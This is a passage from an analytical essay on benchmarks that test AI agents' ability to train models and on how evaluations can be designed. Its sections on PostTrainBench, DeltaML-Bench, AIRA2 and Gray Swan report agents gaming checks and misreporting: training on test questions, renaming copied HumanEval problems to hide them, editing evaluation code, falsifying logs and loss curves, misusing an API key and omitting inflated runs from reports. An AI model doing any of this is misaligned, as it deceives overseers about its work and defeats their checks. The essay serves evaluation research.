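In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 could only create training data, so the experiment didn't test whether it can design a learning method.

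The training that produced these gains also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten main experiments, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The models still passed the check on general abilities because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Results also varied widely by task in Anthropic's earlier experiments on weak supervision. According to The Decoder, the best method recovered 94% of the performance gap on checking mathematics but only 47% on reviewing code.

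### What separates the tasks

Kirgis and colleagues mainly distinguish tasks with a score that a program can check from research without one. That distinction explains why their results differ from Anthropic's, even though both used Claude Opus 4.8. It doesn't explain the results of InnovationEval, where the agents had a score and thousands of GPU-hours but still made little progress.

| Study | What the agent could measure as it worked | What it had to beat | Could it use a known method? |
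|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researchers | The target tests, after half an hour of training | An untreated model, then untested human proposals | Yes |
| AI4AI-Bench | A quick test, but not the 12-hour result | An algorithm that already worked | Yes |
| InnovationEval | The results of its own training runs | A strong existing method, with a published improvement for comparison | No, the method had to be new |
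| Shadow evaluations | No single score, only AI reviews | The standard of a leading conference | Only as part of original research |

Agents seem to do well when they can test many ideas quickly and a known technique fits the problem. Anthropic's agents had both advantages, as did the agents that solved the box-pushing puzzles, where imitation learning was available and a quick test showed that it worked. In InnovationEval, the agents could measure their results, but no technique they knew was good enough. The shadow evaluations also required agents to decide what would count as good evidence. These explanations come from comparing separate studies with different scaffolds and goals, so they are less certain than the individual results.

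How much this limits AI research depends on how much of the work resembles Anthropic's task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents make a share p of the work k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

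With k = 100, the whole process is about twice as fast if p is 50% and about nine times as fast if p is 90%. Nobody has measured p for a leading lab, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

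## Can a good score come without the training it is meant to show?

An agent can get a high score without making the model better at the task, and sometimes without any training code that works. Suppose the arithmetic model rises from 20% to 55% on its 1,000 test problems. Perhaps the agent copied a share m of those problems into the training data, and the model memorised them but still solves only 20% of the rest. Its score is then

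m + (1 − m) · 0.20

which reaches 55% when m is about 0.44. So roughly 440 memorised answers look the same as a real gain in arithmetic.

The agent in this example did write a training program that works. Other shortcuts don't require one:

| What the agent did | Did it need working training code? | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test questions | Yes | Memory of those questions |
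| Used a forbidden outside model to write training data | Yes | Partly the other model's ability |
| Submitted a model that someone else had trained | No | Another team's training |
| Changed the evaluation program | No | Nothing |
| Measured its result on invented data | No | Nothing |

Asking an agent how it got its score is not a reliable check. In InnovationEval, the agents' reports barely mentioned or omitted the repeated runs that had inflated their scores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

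### The shortcuts in PostTrainBench

In early trials of PostTrainBench, an agent in Codex CLI altered the evaluation software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added a judge. After that, agents usually followed the rules, but the judge still raised 23 flags across five agents for training on test data.

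Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Rank and colleagues don't give exact counts for the others, but Kimi K2.5 cheated on four tests, and MiniMax M2.5 cheated on GPQA and function calling.

Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. Others pasted the questions into scripts that were supposed to generate new examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in HumanEval problems but kept their logic, descriptions and tests, apparently to hide the copying. Agents also studied which test questions their model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those questions. In another case, an agent trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval.

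The only substitution in the later runs was Kimi K2.5's submission of an instruction-tuned model. The clearest unauthorised use of resources involved an OpenAI API key, which agents had because some tests use an OpenAI model as a grader. According to the evaluation script, the key is only for scoring. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. Hours later, after its models had repeatedly produced garbled text, it used the key for that purpose anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the agent's prompt by then.

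They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, and Opus 4.6 had more chances to be flagged because it ran three times on every combination, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran only once.

### The judge and the penalty

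The judge is also an agent, GPT-5.1 Codex running in Codex CLI. It checks only whether an agent broke the bans on training with test data and on training or submitting another model. Its instructions allow an agent to look at the test questions but not to train on them, even if the answers are changed. The instructions don't cover API keys, so a run like GPT-5.1 Codex Max's could pass.

Giving a flagged run the base model's score removes the reward for cheating, but it also makes the agent look as if it trained nothing. Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times, and eight of those flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of the scores in its HumanEval average are base model scores, so the average is a poor measure of how well Opus 4.6 can train a model to write code.

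Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss cheating or flag legitimate runs, but they don't report how often. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating on programming problems in unambiguous cases. Cases where an agent bases training examples on its model's wrong answers are more ambiguous. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent writes examples to fix particular test questions. Yet AutoTrainess, which raised scores on the same benchmark, shows the agent a sample of its model's answers so it can work out what to improve.

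### DeltaML-Bench: 48 research repositories

Agents in PostTrainBench have to break a rule to change the evaluation program. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), the agent supplies part of the evaluation. The scoring program calls an `evaluate()` function in the agent's solution and compares its output with a published result. The benchmark therefore depends heavily on checks that real training took place.

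Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 papers that had public code, data and a clear metric. People then spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository, trying to install it and start training on one GPU. They dropped those that failed or would take more than 24 hours to train. The 48 survivors include 23 tasks in computer vision and others in forecasting, molecules and tabular data, but only one in language. For each task, the agent gets the paper, the code, the data and the published result, and has to beat that result on one H100. Where higher is better, the score is

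100 · (agent's result − published result) / published result

with a minimum of zero. Any improvement counts as a success, however small. The published result comes from the paper and not from a fresh run of the original code, so an agent could succeed by luck, or fail because the original code never quite reproduced its own result.

The checks have four layers:

1. **Code.** A program searches the solution for results written directly into the code, words such as "fake", and fallbacks that return a fixed number after an error.
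2. **Training records.** It checks that the saved model is large enough, that the log covers enough batches, that the loss fell, and that the logged result matches the reported one.
3. **Meaning.** A language model can also read the code and judge whether it really trains anything. This layer is optional.
4. **The whole run.** Another language model reads the complete log, including every command, and passes or fails the run.

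The experiments used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Each ran in a plain scaffold and in one that searches through a tree of possible solutions, backtracks from bad ones and analyses failures. The agents had either four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs per task.

| Model and scaffold | Success, 6 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
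| GPT-5, plain | 9.4% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, search | 33.9% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 24.5% | 33.3% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, search | 30.2% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |

The search scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in both settings. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose by about six points in the shorter runs and fell by three in the longer ones. The model's average improvement rose in both, but averages on this benchmark depend on very few tasks. The five best account for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the setup.

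The success rates may also include some gaming. On a task about spotting industrial defects, the audit flagged all four of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs in the plain scaffold. The detailed results still list all four as successes, with an average improvement of zero.

### How much the zeros prove

The search scaffold had 576 runs without a flag. If the checks catch a share s of all gaming, and the runs are roughly independent, zero flags in n runs means that the true rate is probably below

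3 / (n · s)

The limit is about 0.5% with perfect checks and about 5% with checks that catch only one case in ten. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure s, the share of cases the checks catch, or how often the checks flag honest work. They also built the search scaffold themselves and didn't test its parts separately, so they can't tell which part made the difference. They warn against treating the result as proof that the scaffold prevents gaming.

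One of the flagged runs shows how an agent can target the checks. Claude Sonnet 4 had to improve a model that predicts a property of molecules. It spent more than four hours on missing libraries, mismatched shapes and timeouts, and then found that even loading PyTorch made the machine hang. It then replaced the molecules with random numbers and centred their targets on the published error of 0.065. It also raised its count of training batches, altered the recorded loss so that it appeared to fall, and padded the saved model with noise to make the file larger. The agent then reported an error of 0.0264, a 59% improvement. The second layer inspects the same records that the agent falsified, and the review of the full log failed the run.

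Moukpe and colleagues give labels for 45 flagged runs, and a run can have more than one:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Replaced the real data with invented data | 23 |
| Replaced the required model with a trivial one | 15 |
| Wrote the result directly into the code | 12 |
| Falsified files or records to pass the checks | 8 |
| Built the published result into invented targets | 4 |

They also report that 89% of gaming runs had repeated technical failures. Without the figure for honest runs, this doesn't show that failures lead to gaming, since nearly every long run on unfamiliar research code may have repeated failures. Time pressure is an even less convincing explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4 had twelve hours in the plain scaffold, its runs lasted 1.6 hours on average, yet the audit flagged nearly half of them.

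### Cheating by agents in late 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, gives more recent rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Each scenario runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

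| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

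These rates may not carry over to training code. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A ten-hour training job with repeated failures is probably harder than most of Gray Swan's scenarios.

Cheating can also spread among agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The tasks differ from training a model, but several automated research systems let parallel agents read one another's results.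 In such a system, giving a cheating run a score of zero may not stop other agents from copying its method.

### Could unclear rules explain it?

Some apparent cheating may come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt said the test measured "your ability", and Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games without ever disclosing it. When Hoang changed the wording to "own reasoning", Astra used the engine in one of ten games. Hoang argues that a model that misses an implied rule differs from one that knowingly breaks a stated rule.

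A few of the cases in PostTrainBench may have been honest mistakes. The function-calling test is on Hugging Face with its questions in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, apparently without realising that it was the test. An agent could also miss that a public dataset overlaps with the test, or think it is allowed to learn from the questions its model got wrong. In DeltaML-Bench, an agent that swapped a complicated model for a simple one may have believed that any model was allowed. The score is still misleading after an honest mistake, because a model that has memorised the function-calling questions gets the same inflated result whether or not its agent understood the label.

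Unclear rules can't explain why an agent would disguise copied test questions, submit a downloaded model despite an explicit ban, or invent data and falsify its training records. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes refer to instructions not to cheat and ignore them anyway. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* reports that older models given an impossible sorting task often cheated even when the prompt forbade it.

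Clearer wording is also easier to find after the fact. Hoang tried 41 versions of the chess prompt before choosing the best ones for a larger test. Brendan Long, a reader, pointed out in reply that someone using an agent for real work has to know in advance that it will do what they meant.

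## How should an evaluation tell these abilities apart?

An evaluation's designers decide what code to supply, what the agent may change and what it must submit. They also decide who runs the final training, what to compare the result with and what to record. These choices determine whether a high score is evidence that an agent can run training code, edit it or write it.

### What code to supply

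One way to vary how much of the code an agent writes is to delete parts of a working program. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication*, using the code for four published papers. From a set of 85 functions that the experiments needed, averaging 26 lines each, they removed between one and five at a time. The agent received the paper without its numerical results, the rest of the code, and the command that runs the experiment. It passed if its completed code produced every result within 5% of the original code's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models had pass rates close to zero.

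Much of that fall is simple arithmetic. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of writing each function correctly, and the functions are independent, its chance of getting two right is

0.365² = 0.13

and its chance of getting five right is below 1%. A pass mark that requires every part to work can therefore turn a moderate ability to write functions into a score near zero.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents write code from scratch for the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, using the papers and clarifications from their authors. Agents could use the internet but not the authors' own code. The researchers searched the logs for banned websites and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

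Another approach is to give agents papers with whatever materials their authors released. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what was available. For some papers, the agent gets code, data and trained weights. For others, the weights are missing, so it must train the model using the authors' code. For the rest, it must write the code itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents tested, reproduced the chosen result for 41% of the papers with everything available, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code.

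The three groups contain different papers, so the papers without code may also be harder in other ways. The gap between 41% (14 of 34 papers) and 27% (9 of 33) could also be due to chance, because the groups are small. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal papers by altering the same repositories, but they have only four papers, and filling five neat gaps in a program is unlike the work people do in their jobs.

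### What the agent may change

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, start each of their 18 tasks with a working research repository and a list of files that the agent may edit. The tasks cover areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. An agent gets 100 experiments to improve the original method. It decides what to try, but an editor common to all agents writes the change, and the benchmark's own software runs the experiment. The score is the gain on held-out test data as a share of the metric's full range:

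score = max(0, (agent's result − original result) / |best possible − worst possible|)

For accuracy, a score of 0.19 means a gain of 19 percentage points.

All the agents used GPT-5.4, so the comparison is between their search strategies. The second version of the AI Scientist averaged 0.193, and autoresearch, which keeps whatever improves the score, averaged 0.192. An agent that begins like autoresearch but explores more widely when it gets stuck reached 0.208. In September, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reported that a later version of AIDE scored above six of these agents, though the leaders' margins were small compared with the variation between runs. That comparison left out the agent that scored 0.208.

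The shared editor makes the comparison fairer but narrows what it measures. The editor writes each change with a single model call and cannot run and correct the code before the experiment. A high score on FML-bench is therefore good evidence that an agent chooses useful experiments, but weaker evidence that it can write and debug code with its own tools. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that removing those tools may understate what the agents can do.

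### What the agent hands in, and who runs it

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk of accepting only predictions. It gives agents 20 tasks from published papers, such as predicting the properties of molecules or solving mathematical word problems. The agent gets the data and the scoring script but no training code. It has 24 hours on one GPU to write a program and, on most tasks, submit a file of predictions. In the first results, from February 2026, fewer than six in ten runs produced a valid submission. Agents beat the best published result in at least one run on four of the 20 tasks.

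A month later, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reported in *AIRA2* that Meta's AIRA2 agent had beaten the published result on 11 tasks, using eight GPUs for about 72 hours. They then read all the code and found problems that the predictions alone would not have revealed. Only six of the 11 wins were clean. On a test of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the correct answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. On two other tasks, it started with models that people had already trained for a closely related task.

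| The agent hands in | What evaluators can then check | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Accuracy on those questions | The agent looked up the answers |
| Trained weights | Accuracy on new questions as well | Somebody else trained the model |
| Source code, which evaluators run again | Whether the code really produces the result | The code or its data contains test answers |

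PaperBench requires source code, including a script called `reproduce.sh` that runs everything. When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy its code to a fresh machine and run the script there, so results the agent typed in by hand don't count as results of the run. AI4AI-Bench goes further by discarding the weights the agent trained and training again for up to 12 hours.

PaperBench also grades writing and running separately. Each of its 8,316 requirements checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version that grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. An agent can therefore look much more capable when an evaluation grades its code without running it. The submitted scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that many of them did very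 little training.

Letting the agent score itself can also make its work worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions with and without a separate program that scored every attempt on hidden answers. With the separate program, the agent's average percentile among human competitors rose from 72 after 24 hours to 76 after 72 hours. When the agent measured its own results, its average percentile stayed at about 57. Lucky divisions of the data and bugs in the agent's scoring code made poor programs look good, and the search built on those programs.

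### What to compare the result with

RE-Bench, which the evaluator METR published in 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. In each task the agent improves a starting solution, and in most it can check its score at any time. The experts made 71 attempts. Agents did better than people when time was short, but people did better when both had longer. Those agents are now two years old, so the time at which people overtake them has probably changed.

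PaperBench showed the same pattern in 2025. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. The comparison favours the people, because it uses the best of their three attempts and they were allowed to use AI assistants. In the main test, which covered all 20 papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. Current agents would presumably do far better.

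AIRS-Bench compares agents with the best published result, which is hard to beat on some tasks but not on others. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the published accuracy of 90.5% came from fine-tuning a single model from 2019. An agent reached 93.1% by combining two models, a standard technique in Kaggle competitions. *MLS-Bench* (2026) scores agents and the best human methods on one scale across 12 areas of machine learning. The human methods average 42.6, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 28.1 and GPT-5.4 scores 19.5.

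The most useful comparison for telling these abilities apart is between runs of the same agent on the same task with different starting code. Comparing an agent with human results or published records shows how good it is overall, but not which of its abilities explain its performance.

### What to record about the process

FML-bench also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the scoring method. In the February 2026 version, Zou and colleagues ran each agent three times on eight tasks and kept the result with the best test score. The first version of the AI Scientist did best, and they concluded that exploring many different ideas helps. By May they were using 18 tasks, choosing each run's final program without looking at the test data, and averaging the three runs. The same agent now tied for last, and the variety of an agent's solutions had no significant connection with its score.

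The tasks and underlying models also changed, so the scoring may not be the main cause. But keeping the best of several noisy scores favours erratic agents.

Records of the process can also show why a score is low. In the February experiments, AIDE sometimes wrote new components that the program never called, so the original method ran unchanged. From the final score alone, this looks the same as an idea that didn't work. Salunkhe and colleagues found that failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of them didn't fail for lack of GPU time.

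### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Code supplied | Agent may change | Agent hands in | Who runs the final code | Comparison | Process record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hard level | The paper's full code | Anything | Answers about the output | The agent | Reruns of the authors' code | Cost |
| RECLAIM | Whatever the authors released | Anything | A report and the run's outputs | The agent | The paper's result | Full log, which a model audits |
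| RE-Bench | A starting solution | The solution | An improved solution | Depends on the task | Human experts | Score over time, cost |
| FML-bench | A working repository | Listed files | Edited code | The evaluators | The original code | 12 measures of the search |
| AI4AI-Bench | A working repository | Any code in it | Source code | The evaluators, from the beginning | The original code, rerun | Type of each code change |
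| PostTrainBench | Only a test script | Its own code | Weights | The agent | The makers' own models | Log, which a model checks for cheating |
| AIRS-Bench | Only a scoring script | Its own code | Mostly predictions | The agent | Best published result | Share of valid submissions |
| PaperBench | None | Its own code | Source code | The evaluators, on a fresh machine | A list of requirements, and people on some papers | Log, which a program searches for banned sites |

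None of these benchmarks varies the agent's freedom while keeping the task the same. An agent that scores 90% on CORE-Bench and 30% on PaperBench may be worse at writing code than at running it, but the papers, the time limits and the grading also differ.

### One task under four conditions

A test for a single task could separate the abilities directly. Take the arithmetic example and give the same agent four different folders:

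| Condition | What the agent finds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripts only** | `train.py`, locked, with fixed settings | Launch it, watch it and restart it |
| **Options** | The same locked script with adjustable settings | Also choose the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs |
| **Starter code** | The same script, unlocked | Also change any line |
| **Empty folder** | No training script | Write the whole program |

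The data, base model, libraries, GPU, time limit, scaffold, general advice and stopping rule should be identical. Evaluators should keep the final test problems to themselves and give the agent a separate practice set.

The supplied script should have room for improvement, because otherwise giving the agent more freedom can't raise the score. Suppose the script's learning rate is ten times too low and its loss is computed on the questions as well as the solutions. An agent that can only run the script can't fix either problem. If it can also change the script's options, it can fix the learning rate, and if it can edit the starter code, it can fix both. An agent that starts with an empty folder has to write code that avoids both problems.

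Suppose the average scores come out like this:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Scripts only | 40% |
| Options | 46% |
| Starter code | 54% |
| Empty folder | 47% |

Tuning then added 6 points and editing added another 8. The agent scored 7 points lower when it had to write everything than when it started from a working program. If it had scored lower with the starter code than with options, that would have meant it damaged a working program or wasted its time, because it could have left the code alone and changed only the options.

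When the agent starts from an empty folder, evaluators also have to decide which libraries it can use. Allowing a library with a ready-made trainer, as PostTrainBench does, is a sensible default. To test whether the agent can also write the training loop, evaluators should run a version with only PyTorch.

### Planted faults

The four conditions don't measure debugging well, because an agent that writes clean code has little to debug. A separate test can give every agent the same broken programs. Evaluators take a training program they know is correct, plant one fault in it and ask the agent to get the program working.

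| Kind | Planted fault | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | Labels one token longer than the predictions | A crash on the first batch |
| Loud | One very long problem late in the data | An out-of-memory failure after an hour |
| Loud | A settings file missing from the checkpoint | An error from `evaluate.py` |
| Silent | A loss that averages batches of unequal size | A falling loss and a plausible score |
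| Silent | A chat template that differs from the test's | A falling loss and a low score |
| Silent | Optimiser state lost when the run resumes | A slightly different loss curve |

A repaired program can run and still give wrong results. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the agents' first attempt crashed 69% of the time. Agents got the code running again in 29% of runs but got it correct in only 19%, so roughly a third of the repaired programs that ran were still wrong. Evaluators should therefore compare the repaired program with the correct one. They can feed both the same batch and check that the tokens, loss and gradients agree.

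An evaluation can separate these abilities by testing the same silent fault with different instructions. If the prompt is only "train this model", the agent has to notice that something is wrong. If the agent is also told that the score should be about 15 points higher, it knows there is a problem but still has to find the cause. A third version can describe the cause and leave the agent to write the fix. Comparing results across the three versions shows whether the agent's weak point is noticing the fault, diagnosing it or coding the fix. Some of the programs should have no fault, because otherwise an agent that tries to repair every program would look like a good debugger.

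### Controls

The evaluation should include a search program without AI, such as the classical optimiser TPE, with the same settings to tune and the same GPU time as the agent in the options condition. If TPE also reaches 46%, an ordinary search could have produced the agent's 6-point gain from tuning. TPE is also a fair baseline for the agent that edits code, since it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues.

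Evaluators should delete every weight the agent trained, run its source code on a fresh machine and score the result on the hidden problems. This rerun catches downloaded models, edited checkpoints and programs that worked only because of a leftover file. It doesn't catch test questions hidden in the training data, so evaluators still need to search for those.

A rerun also shows where the variation comes from. If σ_a is the spread due to the agent writing different programs and σ_t the spread from training the same program again, a score averaged over m reruns has variance

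σ_a² + σ_t² / m

Rerunning the same program averages out the variation between its runs, but not the variation between the programs the agent writes. If the agent sometimes writes a good program and sometimes a bad one, only more runs of the agent will help.

A person or a language model should label each change the agent makes to the code as altering the training run or the learning method, as in AI4AI-Bench. Evaluators should also undo the changes one at a time and retrain to see which ones mattered. If restoring the original learning rate removes most of the 8-point gain from editing, the agent mainly used its access to the code to tune hyperparameters.

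### How many runs

Two agents of equal ability will rarely get equal scores, so each condition needs repeated runs. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs and δ the true difference that the evaluation should be able to detect. The number of runs per condition is about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists.

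With a spread of 2 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes

15.7 × 2² / 4² = 3.9

or about 4 runs per condition. A 2-point difference takes 15.7, or about 16. Halving the difference always multiplies the number of runs by four.

| Spread between runs | Runs to detect 4 points | Runs to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 16 |
| 5 points | 25 | 99 |
| 10 points | 99 | 393 |

These are minimums. The formula treats the spread as known, and estimating it from the runs increases the number of runs needed from 4 to 6 and from 16 to 17. Four conditions also require six pairwise comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the six raises the formula's results from 4 and 16 to 7 and 25.

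A spread of 2 points is optimistic for a single task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a spread of 51 points on function calling, and by the formula, detecting a 4-point difference at that spread would take more than 2,500 runs. When some runs fail completely, it is better to report the share that fail and the average score of the rest. A few trial runs will show whether scores are close together or some runs fail completely.

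For planted faults the result is a success or a failure, and the corresponding formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If an agent repairs 80% of loud faults and 50% of silent ones, evaluators need about 36 attempts at each kind to detect the difference. They should spread these attempts over many different faults, because 36 attempts at one wrong loss mask would show only how well the agent repairs that mask.

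### What it would cost

Suppose each run lasts ten hours on one H100 and the clean rerun takes another two. Sixteen runs in each of the four conditions, plus 16 of the optimiser, come to 80 runs and 960 GPU-hours. At Salunkhe and colleagues' rate of $2 an hour, that is about $1,900. The most expensive agent in PostTrainBench cost roughly $33 a run in model fees, which would add about $2,100 for the 64 agent runs. The total for one model on one task is about $4,000, or about $1,000 with 4 runs per condition and 4 of the optimiser.

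Covering more models and tasks makes the design expensive. Five models on ten tasks would cost about $200,000 with 16 runs per condition. For comparison, the main experiment in FML-bench had 324 runs of about 30 hours each, or about 9,600 hours in total. A cheaper plan is to start with 4 runs per condition, which is enough to detect large differences, and add more only where the results are close.

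People's time can cost more than computing. Each list of requirements in PaperBench took several weeks to write with one of the original paper's authors. Grading one attempt took tens of hours by hand, or about $66 with a language model. The four-condition test avoids most of this work because its main score is a count of correct answers, but somebody still has to write the starter code, plant the faults and check the labels on the edits.

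### Real work mixes all the levels

One could argue that a good evaluation should give the agent a realistic project and measure only the outcome. An engineer might launch a script, change two settings and rewrite the data loader all in one day. Few people have to work with `train.py` locked, and an agent that does badly under that restriction may still be very useful in an ordinary job.

That argument is largely right for someone deciding whether to use an agent. A team with a working code base should care most about the starter-code condition, because it is closest to the team's daily work, and could reasonably skip the others. RECLAIM is valuable for the same reason, since its papers come with whatever code their authors actually published.

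A realistic project is much less useful for explaining a result or predicting how well it will carry over to other projects. If an agent raises a model's score by 15 points in a company's repository, neither the company nor forecasters of AI research can tell how much of the gain depended on the repository. The same agent might produce no gain for a team that starts with an empty folder.

The two kinds of test work well together. Evaluators can run many realistic projects once each, recording which files the agent opened, what it changed and how long it spent on each, then use the four conditions on a few tasks where the cause of success or failure is unclear. If agents that do well in the empty folder also do well on new projects with little code, the artificial test is useful. If they don't, evaluators should trust the realistic projects and look for what the four conditions leave out.
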